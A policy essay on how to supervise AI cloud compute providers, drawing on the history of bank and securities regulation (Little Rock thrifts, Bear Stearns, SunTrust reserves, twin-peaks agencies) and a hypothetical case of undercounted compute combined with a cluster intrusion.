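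### The office that lost its supervisors

In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, moved to Dallas and lost nearly everyone who knew how to do its supervisory work. It oversaw savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent the money out as mortgages. The move was rushed and the relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents were left to supervise almost 500 thrifts in five states, whereas later in the decade a supervisor normally had no more than three thrifts.

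Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered thrifts in this district with those elsewhere. Both groups were subject to the same rules, and the office had moved for a better airport, not because of anything the thrifts had done. By the end of 1985, according to a 2018 draft of the study, thrifts in the depleted district had shifted about an extra 7 per cent of their assets into risky property lending. They also grew 15 to 21 per cent faster than thrifts elsewhere.

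Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the lapse, which cost the deposit insurer $5.4 billion. The oil and property boom in Texas at the time does not seem to explain the risky lending. The result hardly changed when they left Texas out, and similar commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, took on no extra risk.

The thrifts' own reports would have misled anyone who relied on them. Their reported capital ratios, which supervisors watched, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other thrifts. Once Kandrac and Schlusche removed doubtful items such as goodwill and deferred losses, the ratio had fallen by about one point. A cloud company has at least as much freedom in how it counts utilisation or separates one training run from the next, and a regulator would need to know how such figures can be manipulated in order to object.

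It is hard to say how much of the damage came from lost skill and how much from having so few people. In the thrift system, examiners checked the books against the rules, but only supervisors had the authority to judge what a loan was worth. The supervisors were the ones who left in large numbers, and the office's president had warned beforehand that their skills were "not routinely available in any job market". That suggests the district mainly missed their judgement. But it also carried out 28 per cent fewer examinations, and trainees made up about twice the usual share of its examiners.

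In early 1986 the other 11 districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations more than tripled from the previous year, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, largely because of what the visitors had found. The build-up of risky lending stopped. None of the visitors knew the local thrifts, so general skill and the authority to use it evidently helped a lot on their own. Kandrac and Schlusche think local knowledge might have helped further.

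They also note that their result seems to conflict a little with the rotation study, in which the number of examiners made no difference. The two can be reconciled, because a state with a fifth more examiners than its neighbour may get little for the money, whereas two agents can't supervise 500 firms at all. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, the study of Federal Reserve districts, falls between them, since banks there took less risk when supervisors gave them more hours. None of the three studies isolates the effect of skill.

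The small technical teams that now test frontier models are at least as fragile as the Little Rock office was. An AI company could hire away half of such a team in a month. The agency would keep all its powers and still receive companies' reports, but it would have fewer people able to assess them.

### Trained auditors and hurried engineers

Private auditors visit the factories that supply large brands and check them against a code of conduct covering areas such as working hours and safety. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. According to the researchers' 2021 summary, teams with less training or less experience found fewer violations. So did all-male teams, teams that had visited the supplier before, and teams paid by the supplier instead of the buyer.

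This study comes closer than the banking studies to showing that skill changes what an inspection finds, because the auditors did the same kind of task but differed in preparation. It captures incentive separately, through who paid for the audit. But nobody repeated the audits, whereas technicians did in the Gujarat experiment. An audit firm may send its best people to the suppliers it already distrusts, where any auditors would find more violations. A returning team might find fewer violations because the factory has fixed problems, or because the auditors have come to like the manager.

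If familiarity does make auditors more lenient, long postings have a drawback as well as a benefit. An examiner who spends five years at one cloud company would learn its systems thoroughly but would also get to know its engineers well.

The US Patent and Trademark Office is a better comparison than any bank supervisor for a regulator full of technical staff. It employs thousands of engineers and scientists to decide which inventions deserve a patent. Experience does not appear to make them stricter, and Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found in 2012 that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and granted more patents. These examiners may have learned to spot a good application quickly, but the office also gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. In 2017, Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that examiners searched less and granted more when a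 promotion cut their time. An agency can evidently hire capable engineers and still lose much of the benefit by giving them too little time.

None of the studies in this section is about compute providers. They also don't compare how an engineer, a lawyer and a bank examiner read the same report, so the table of three readers is still a guess.

### The SEC as a supervisor of investment banks

From 2004 to 2008 the SEC, an investor-protection agency, tried to do a systemic-risk regulator's job through a voluntary programme that covered Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. No American agency had clear authority over the parent companies of such investment banks, and the European Union wanted someone to supervise each group as a whole. According to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*, volunteering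 let the firms keep their European operations out of EU oversight.

The SEC's work closely resembled bank supervision. Its staff met the firms' risk managers regularly, reviewed their models, and expected each firm to hold enough cash to last a year without new unsecured loans. Bear Stearns met the requirements until shortly before it collapsed. Between 10 and 13 March 2008, its cash fell from about $18 billion to $2 billion. Lenders had begun to refuse it loans even against good collateral, which the SEC had assumed they would keep accepting when it set the cash requirement.

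The agency's internal watchdog reported that September, in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The audit found "serious deficiencies" in the oversight, and found that Bear Stearns had not always complied "with the spirit" of the programme, as Scholl, in *SEC Dropped The Ball*, reported for CBS News. Several of its findings bear on expertise:

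- SEC staff knew that Bear Stearns was piling up mortgage securities beyond its own internal limits, and did not make it stop.
- They knew that the firm had borrowed very heavily, and set no limit on its borrowing.
- They knew that its risk managers were short of staff and at times short of expertise in mortgages, and did not press hard for a change.
- They let the firms' internal auditors do work on risk controls that the rules gave to outside auditors.
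- A separate SEC division took so long to review Bear Stearns' annual report that investors went without information they could have used.

The staff had found the firm's main weakness and could describe it, but they misjudged how serious it was and chose the wrong response. A securities regulator's habits might explain this. Someone who has spent a career checking whether firms follow the rules may relax when a firm does, and Bear Stearns had the capital the rules required. But the same facts would also fit a team that understood the danger and didn't expect its bosses to support a fight with a Wall Street bank. The last item on the list is harder to attribute to unfamiliar work, because reviewing annual reports was a core part of the SEC's job.

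The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme as the audit came out. He accepted that it had been flawed from the beginning and blamed its design, saying, "Voluntary regulation does not work." The firms could leave whenever they liked, which reduced the staff's leverage, and Congress had never given the SEC specific authority over the parent companies, although Cox had asked for it. The division that ran the programme disputed much of the audit.

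Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. Leaving was harder than it sounds, because a firm that left would have had to satisfy the EU in some other way. The Inspector General also complained that staff hadn't pushed Bear Stearns hard enough, and the firm couldn't have defied demands they didn't make. Lack of people is probably a better excuse. Press reports that autumn said the team responsible for examining the parent companies had seven people, for firms with combined assets of more than $4 trillion. Even experienced central bankers would have struggled with a team that small.

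Supervisors with the supposedly right background did not do obviously better. The Federal Reserve and the OCC oversaw Citigroup with full legal powers and many more examiners, but it still needed $45 billion of public money. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had specialised in such institutions since 1989. A congressional investigation, as Agarwal and colleagues summarise it, largely blamed delayed action by regulators who were at odds. Bear Stearns is therefore weak evidence that securities regulators can't supervise for systemic risk, and fairly good evidence that an agency should not take on the job with seven people and without a statute, which the White House accord also lacks.

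### Experts who come from the industry, or hope to join it

Most people who understand AI data centres work for the companies that own the centres. An agency that hires these experts will later lose many of them back to those companies. Critics of this "revolving door" fear that experts go easy on the industry, out of loyalty to old colleagues or in the hope of a job.

Most of the research is about regulators' future jobs. deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. They tested two predictions: an ambitious lawyer should fight hard to show skill if that is what law firms hire for, but avoid making enemies if firms hire for contacts. One measure of how hard the lawyers fought was whether the SEC named the chief executive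 as a defendant. The results mostly fitted the first prediction, with some sign of the second among lawyers based in Washington.

The rotation study suggests the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues used online CVs to count how many examiners in each state later moved to jobs in finance. States where more examiners did so had stricter examiners, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if the prospect of those jobs made examiners lenient. The economists treat a later job in finance as a sign of quality. That's reasonable, but the count then reflects both examiners' skill and their temptation to be lenient, so it can't show the effect of temptation alone.

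Others think the SEC study looked in the wrong place. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he didn't dispute its findings, but that current and former SEC staff were often in contact long before a case reached court. A sample of lawsuits also omits any investigation that a lawyer quietly dropped. POGO's *Dangerous Liaisons* accuses former staff of helping companies influence SEC rules and soften its enforcement. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judge the research on enforcement staff inconclusive and look at the agency's elites instead. Leaders such as Clayton, who came to the SEC from a Wall Street law firm, help decide which cases the staff bring, so comparing trial lawyers would reveal little about the leaders' sympathies.

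The clearest contrary finding concerns patent examiners, who are engineers and scientists. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality.

The difference between the lawyers and the patent examiners may come from the kind of work they do. A trial lawyer impresses a future employer by beating it or a similar company in court, whereas a patent examiner pleases a company mainly by granting its applications. A compute regulator would do both kinds of work. An engineer who finds a flaw that Google's own security team missed has given Google a reason to hire her. An engineer who decides whether a data centre's customer checks are good enough, or whether to accept its utilisation figure, is closer to the patent examiner, and it would be sensible to have a colleague review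 those decisions.

There is much less evidence on regulators hired from the industry. An engineer who used to run a cloud company's meters knows how someone could make them read low, and no amount of training would give an outsider quite the same knowledge. She may also own the company's shares, have friends there, and share its view of which risks can be dismissed. US law already addresses the shares by barring federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but friendships and opinions are harder to regulate. A compute regulator would also have a small labour market to hire from, and the perhaps dozen large providers it oversaw would compete with it for staff. Banning its staff from joining any of those providers for two years after they leave would reduce the temptation to favour a future employer, but it would probably also deter many applicants.

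## Conflicts between the two mandates and ways to divide authority

Two agencies with capable staff and enough time can still want opposite things from the same report. In November 1998 SunTrust, an Atlanta bank with about $61 billion in assets, cut its reserves for bad loans by $100 million because the SEC objected to them. Bank supervisors had been urging banks to prepare for a downturn, which is the purpose of such reserves.

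### SunTrust's reserves

A loan-loss reserve is a bank's estimate of how much of its lending it won't get back. Any addition to the reserve, called a provision, counts as a cost and lowers that year's profit. Suppose a bank earns $500 million a year before provisions, and its loans lose $50 million of their value in a good year and $250 million in a bad one. It could report its profits in two ways:

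| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the bank provides for each year's losses as they arise | $450 million | $250 million |
| Profit if it provides $150 million every year | $350 million | $350 million |

The two-year total is $700 million either way. A bank supervisor would prefer the steady provisions because the bank would then start the bad year with an extra $100 million set aside. But a securities regulator would see a company hiding a 44 per cent fall in profit.

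The SEC had leverage over SunTrust because the bank wanted to buy a rival, Crestar, for about $7.5 billion and needed the agency to clear the documents for a shareholder vote. SunTrust maintained that it had followed the rules, but it gave in to get the deal through. It reduced its provisions for 1994, 1995 and 1996 by $25 million, $35 million and $40 million, which raised its after-tax profit for those years by $61 million. Its reserve fell from $766 million to $666 million, according to American Banker's *SunTrust Yields In Tug-of-War With SEC Over Loss Reserves*. At the end of September, the reserve had been 1.79 per cent of SunTrust's loans, slightly below the industry average of 1.82 per cent.

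In 1999, accounting rules let a bank count a loss only if it had probably already happened. Wall and Koch (2000), in *Bank Loan-Loss Accounting*, give the example of a textile plant, the main employer in its town, that closes on 1 December. The local bank must count the likely loan losses in that year's accounts, even though nobody has missed a payment yet. But the SEC told lenders to leave out of their 1999 accounts any losses they expected from computers failing to handle the year 2000. Waiting until a loss has probably happened looks too late to a bank supervisor, but for an investor it keeps managers' guesses out of the profit figure.

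On the day SunTrust gave in, the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote to the SEC urging "extreme caution" before it forced banks to reduce reserves, as American Banker's *OCC and Fed Join Forces To Curb SEC Campaign* reported. Both sides took the argument to Congress in June 1999 and cited the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as evidence. Federal Reserve governor Meyer (1999), in *Loan-loss reserves*, said the crisis showed why banks need conservative reserves. SEC general counsel Goldschmid (1999), in *Loan Loss Allowances*, blamed lax accounting that had let insolvent lenders look solvent. He denied that the SEC wanted low reserves and said its staff also questioned reserves that looked too small.

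The OCC told Congress that the two mandates "are not in conflict", because reserves that protect a bank's capital also protect its investors. That is true for a shareholder who owns the bank through both years in the table. But a shareholder who sells after the good year, at a price based on a profit of $350 million instead of $450 million, probably gets too little. Another weakness in the supervisors' case is that a larger reserve brings no new money into a bank. As Wall and Koch explain, it lowers the bank's reported equity by the same amount it adds to the reserve, leaving taxes aside. A larger reserve makes the bank safer only indirectly, for instance by limiting the dividends it may pay.

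The agencies promised in March 1999 to work together. Ten weeks later the SEC told banks to follow new accounting guidance, and some bankers took this as a hint to cut their reserves that quarter. The Federal Reserve issued its own letter the next day to reassure them. In July the SEC agreed to consult bank regulators before taking significant action over a bank's reserves. It published detailed guidance in July 2001, after 32 months.

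### What happened to reserves afterwards

The SEC oversees publicly traded banks and banks owned by publicly traded companies, so privately held banks offer a comparison. *Loan Loss Reserves, Accounting Constraints, and Bank Ownership Structure* (Balla and Rose, 2011) uses quarterly data on 13,317 banks from 1992 to mid-2007.

Before the SunTrust case, public banks held larger reserves than similar private banks, by 0.136 per cent of assets. Afterwards the gap was 0.072 per cent. In their most direct test, Balla and Rose estimate that public banks' reserves fell relative to private banks' by about 6 per cent of the median reserve, or roughly $31 million for a bank of SunTrust's size. The fall was 4.4 per cent when they looked only at the two years on either side of the case, which leaves out the 2001 recession. Public banks' quarterly provisions fell relative to private banks' by about 41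 per cent of the median.

Balla and Rose conclude that if public banks had not cut their provisions, they would probably have entered the 2007–09 financial crisis with substantially higher reserves. But the difference looks too small to have mattered much. It was 6 per cent of the median reserve, or about 0.05 per cent of a bank's assets, and many banks lost far more than that in the crisis.

Banks that smooth their profits make larger loan loss provisions when they earn more. Balla and Rose (2015), in *Loan loss provisions, accounting constraints, and bank ownership structure*, found that soon after the SEC's action, this link weakened at public banks but not at private ones. Later it weakened at both. Bank supervisors may have spread the new practice to private banks, although other changes could also explain the later weakening.

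Smaller reserves might still be more accurate. Beck and Narayanamoorthy (2013), in *Did the SEC impact banks' loan loss reserve policies and their informativeness?*, found that after the SEC intervened, strong banks' reserves predicted later losses better, while weak banks' reserves predicted them worse. Weak banks have a reason to understate their losses, and supervisors worry about them most. But Ryan and Keeley (2013), in *Discussion of "Did the SEC impact banks' loan loss reserve policies and their informativeness?"*, attribute the pattern mainly to consumer loans, which produced most of the losses in those years because a property boom kept losses on other loans very low. It is therefore still unclear whether the SEC made weak banks' reports less accurate.

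### One figure for two purposes

The two mandates could also conflict over a compute provider's estimate of how much computation a customer used. The 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example used between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on utilisation. An overseer worried about dangerous models would want the provider to assume the high figure, so that no large training run is wrongly counted as below a threshold. The SEC would object if the provider gave investors the same figure as proof of demand for its chips.

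Wall and Koch describe a principle from accounting that would help here: published accounts should suit people who have no power to demand other information. A supervisor can demand the details in private, so it doesn't need the published figure to suit its purposes. A compute provider could publish its best estimate and give the overseer the full range of estimates and the raw logs.

Keeping two sets of figures is risky because the private set can be more lenient than the published one. Goldschmid pointed out that the savings and loan associations of the 1980s reported to their supervisors under special rules that made them look healthier than ordinary accounting would have. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring reports to bank regulators to follow ordinary accounting rules or stricter ones. A compute law could likewise let a provider's private figures be more cautious than its published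 ones, but not more lenient.

### Confidential findings and public disclosure

US bank regulators treat their examiners' findings as government property, and a bank that publishes its own rating without permission breaks the law. Securities law also forbids the bank to mislead its investors. Lawyers usually reconcile the two duties by disclosing the facts and leaving out the examiners' opinion. For example, the bank can say that its bad loans have risen, but not that its supervisor has downgraded it.

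This doesn't work when the supervisor's opinion itself matters to investors. If supervisors think a bank's reserve is too small, investors would want to know even if the accountants are satisfied, because supervisors can stop the bank's dividends or close it. Wall and Koch make this point about reserves, but it would apply equally to a regulator that could order a cloud company to shut down a cluster.

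Bank of America's purchase of the investment bank Merrill Lynch shows how badly the two duties can clash. Bank of America's shareholders approved the deal on 5 December 2008. Within two weeks, Merrill's losses had grown so much that Bank of America's chief executive, Ken Lewis, considered backing out. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke pressed him to go ahead, and they discussed government support for Bank of America. The deal closed on 1 January. Shareholders learned on 16 January that the company would receive $20 billion of public money.

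Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reported that Paulson had not kept the SEC's chairman informed during these talks. The SEC later sued Bank of America for failing to tell shareholders about Merrill's losses before they voted, and the bank paid $150 million to settle. The central bankers had a serious reason to keep quiet, since an announcement during a panic could have brought down Merrill and perhaps other firms. But the shareholders were paying for a company whose condition they didn't know, and the SEC, which was responsible for protecting them, couldn't argue on their behalf because nobody had told it there was a problem.

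For compute providers, the law would have to let a supervisor share a confidential finding with the SEC without making it public. It would also have to specify who decides when the secrecy ends. An official who has kept a weakness secret for six months has a reason to keep doing so, at least because people will ask why it wasn't disclosed sooner.

### An undercount and an intruder

Suppose a listed AI cloud company has a cluster of 70,000 chips in Virginia and rents most of it to one developer for a 60-day training run. The company's logs show that the run used 60,000 chips and about 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An engineer then finds that the other 10,000 chips were also busy throughout, but the logging software had left them out. If the developer was using them, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to bring the developer under New York's new AI law.

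While looking for the cause, she discovers that someone has been using a stolen administrator's account since before the run began. The intruder could have copied the developer's model. He could also have altered the logging software to hide his own use of the missing chips, in which case the original figure for the developer was right. Nobody can settle the compute count without investigating the break-in and checking the developer's training logs.

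The table shows how three agencies might handle this. It assumes that Congress has put the company under a bank-style supervisor, with the 36-hour reporting deadline US banks now face, and that the pending incident rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is in force and covers the company. The SEC column follows that agency's current rules.

| | Bank-style supervisor | SEC | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
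| **Who hears first** | The supervisor, in private | The SEC and the public, at the same time | CISA, in private |
| **When** | By Tuesday night | By the following Wednesday, if the company decides on Thursday that the break-in is material | By Thursday morning |
| **What staff check** | Who else the stolen account could reach, why nobody noticed, and whether the chip count is now right | Whether the notice is accurate, and whether earlier reports misled investors | How the intruder got in, and whether the same method would work elsewhere |
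| **What becomes public** | Usually nothing, unless a formal order follows | The nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the break-in | Perhaps a warning to other companies that doesn't name this one |
| **Sanction** | An order to fix the weakness, then fines | A penalty for a false or late statement; shareholders may also sue | A subpoena if the company fails to report |

The company's security team may want to watch the intruder quietly for two weeks to find out what he has taken. CISA and the supervisor might well agree, but neither can extend the SEC's disclosure deadline. By the following Wednesday, the company must either disclose the intrusion or get the attorney general to allow a delay.

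The undercount gets much less attention than the break-in. The SEC would care about it mainly if the company had failed to bill for the missing hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, those hours would be worth about $43 million, a small amount for a company with $10 billion in revenue. CISA would care only if the intruder had caused the undercount. New York's AI office would want to know, but the cloud company doesn't have to tell it anything. The Commerce Department would probably have no reason to get involved, because the chips are in Virginia. But if the cluster were abroad and the 10,000 unlogged chips had gone to a Chinese-owned customer, the department could demand the records and fine the company.

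Only the supervisor in the first column would routinely ask about both problems, and that supervisor doesn't exist. The law behind CISA's rule also generally stops other agencies from punishing a company based solely on its report to CISA. This should make companies more candid with CISA, but another agency would often have to gather the evidence again itself.

### Twin peaks and the case for focused missions

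In 1995 Michael Taylor, an academic who had worked at the Bank of England, proposed splitting British financial regulation between two agencies. A Financial Stability Commission would oversee the soundness of firms and of the system, and a Consumer Protection Commission would protect customers. The plan became known as "twin peaks". Taylor recalls that before he proposed it, people who noticed the structure of regulation at all thought it made little practical difference. According to The Independent's *Regulators back Taylor's twin-peaks theory*, at least two senior regulators supported the split, but the Labour Party preferred one large agency. Labour won the 1997 election and created the Financial Services Authority (FSA).

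Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, gave a theoretical argument for agencies with a single mission. Officials seldom earn large bonuses, so they work hard partly to build a reputation. Outsiders judge an official's ability from her results, which also depend on luck. In a simple model of this kind, with *n* equally important tasks that call on the same ability, one extra unit of success on any task raises outsiders' estimate of her ability by:

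**variation in ability ÷ (*n* × variation in ability + variation in luck)**

If ability and luck vary equally, one more unit of success on a task raises outsiders' estimate of an official's ability by half a unit when she has one task, a third when she has two and a fifth when she has four. Outsiders also learn about her from her other tasks, so success on any one task changes their estimate less, and she has less reason to work at it.

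The problem is worse when outsiders aren't sure which mission an agency is pursuing. If a regulator goes easy on a cloud company, it may have missed a security problem or succeeded in helping a domestic industry grow, and outsiders who can't tell which can't hold anyone to account. Dewatripont and his colleagues also found that a strong profession can give an agency a sense of mission. A unit of security engineers who care what others in their profession think of them might do good work even inside an agency with muddled aims.

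The argument is about effort, though, and the SEC's staff put so much effort into their own mission in the SunTrust case that they interfered with another agency's. An agency with one aim has little reason to consider the harm it does to another agency's aim. Splitting authority also leaves gaps, such as the undercount in the example above, and duplicates work, since the cloud company would be explaining the same logs to three agencies while trying to remove an intruder.

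### Countries that split their regulators

Australia adopted twin peaks in 1998. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and a separate commission, ASIC, oversees companies, markets and the treatment of customers. HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed in March 2001 owing billions of dollars, and a royal commission found that APRA had missed warning signs and acted too slowly. APRA had lost many experienced insurance supervisors when their work moved from Canberra to Sydney, much as the American thrift supervisors at Little Rock had resigned rather than move to Dallas.

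None of Australia's large banks failed in 2008, although the government guaranteed much of their borrowing. A decade later another royal commission found that banks had charged fees to dead customers, and it criticised ASIC for negotiating with companies when it should have taken them to court. The commission still recommended keeping the two agencies, with a legal duty to cooperate and a new body to assess them.

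The Netherlands had split its regulators by 2002 but still had to nationalise the Dutch operations of Fortis, including ABN AMRO, in 2008. Britain had a single regulator, the FSA, which admitted that it had supervised Northern Rock poorly before the run on the bank in 2007. Critics said the FSA had neglected the soundness of banks in favour of consumer matters. Britain adopted a version of Taylor's plan in 2013. Singapore has kept a single regulator, its central bank. It had no bank failures in 2008, but thousands of small investors there lost money on notes linked to Lehman Brothers.

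These countries differ in far more than the structure of their regulators, and each has had only a few crises to judge by. *The Road From "Twin Peaks"* (Taylor, 2009) compares the single agency and the split as possible reforms for the United States. Neither model has clearly worked better, but the record suggests that reorganisation can itself be dangerous, because experienced people leave just as the new agency needs them.

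### Dividing the oversight of compute providers

A single compute regulator would handle the first week of the invented incident best, because one team would see both the missing chips and the stolen account and notice that each might explain the other. But the agency would have to hire data-centre engineers, computer intrusion specialists, accountants, securities lawyers and a few experts in data-centre debt. They would all compete for the attention of one director, who alone would decide whether to publish. If a single agency had overseen SunTrust, it might have settled the question of reserves in a month, but Congress and the public would probably never have heard the losing argument.

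Dividing authority between two agencies by objective would keep that argument public. The twin peaks model from financial regulation doesn't fit compute providers well, because neither agency would be responsible for the harm a stolen model does to people who are neither investors nor customers. A better split might make one new agency responsible for safety, meaning secure clusters, accurate compute counts and an orderly plan for a provider that fails, while the SEC keeps its present role.

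The safety agency would hire mostly engineers and security testers, with some credit analysts. The SEC would need a few engineers, because without them it could not challenge a company's utilisation figures. The two agencies would also need a way to settle disputes quickly. In Britain, the prudential regulator can block an action by the conduct regulator that might threaten financial stability. A similar American rule could let the safety agency delay a company's public notice for, say, 30 days. The company would then have to publish unless a court approved a longer delay.

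A lead agency with joint teams would disturb existing institutions least. One agency would receive every report and send out a team that includes staff from the others, as the EU's financial authorities do with cloud companies. For American compute providers, the lead agency would need engineers who can investigate. It could borrow lawyers from the SEC, export investigators from the Commerce Department and bank examiners from the Federal Reserve. If all the agencies used the same form and deadline, a cloud company could report once.

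The SunTrust case shows how such an arrangement can break down. The agencies had a joint letter and regular meetings by March 1999, but they were still confusing the banks in May. Meyer warned that agreement between the heads of agencies isn't enough if the staff who deal with individual banks don't understand it. Borrowed staff may also return to their own agency when it has an emergency, and a serious break-in at a large cloud company might cause emergencies at several agencies at once.

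An industry body under public supervision would find experts most easily, because it could pay industry salaries and borrow engineers from its members. The FINRA-like watchdog that the administration considered in July would be one such body. Another is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American reactor operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It sends teams of engineers, some on loan from other plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. It keeps its ratings confidential, but a poor one can raise a plant's insurance premium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs its own inspections and can shut a reactor down.

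Reactor operators have good reason to criticise each other, because an accident at one plant could close them all, and many of them don't compete for the same customers. Cloud companies compete fiercely, so a provider might not want a rival's engineer to see how an intruder got into its cluster. Some providers also own shares in the developers whose training runs they would be checking. Inspectors from different bodies can also miss the same problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, which neither the institute nor the commission had caught in time.

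The public agency overseeing such a body would therefore need its own technical team, large enough to repeat a sample of the inspections. The team could be much smaller than a full regulator's staff, but it would need people who can read power records and network logs.
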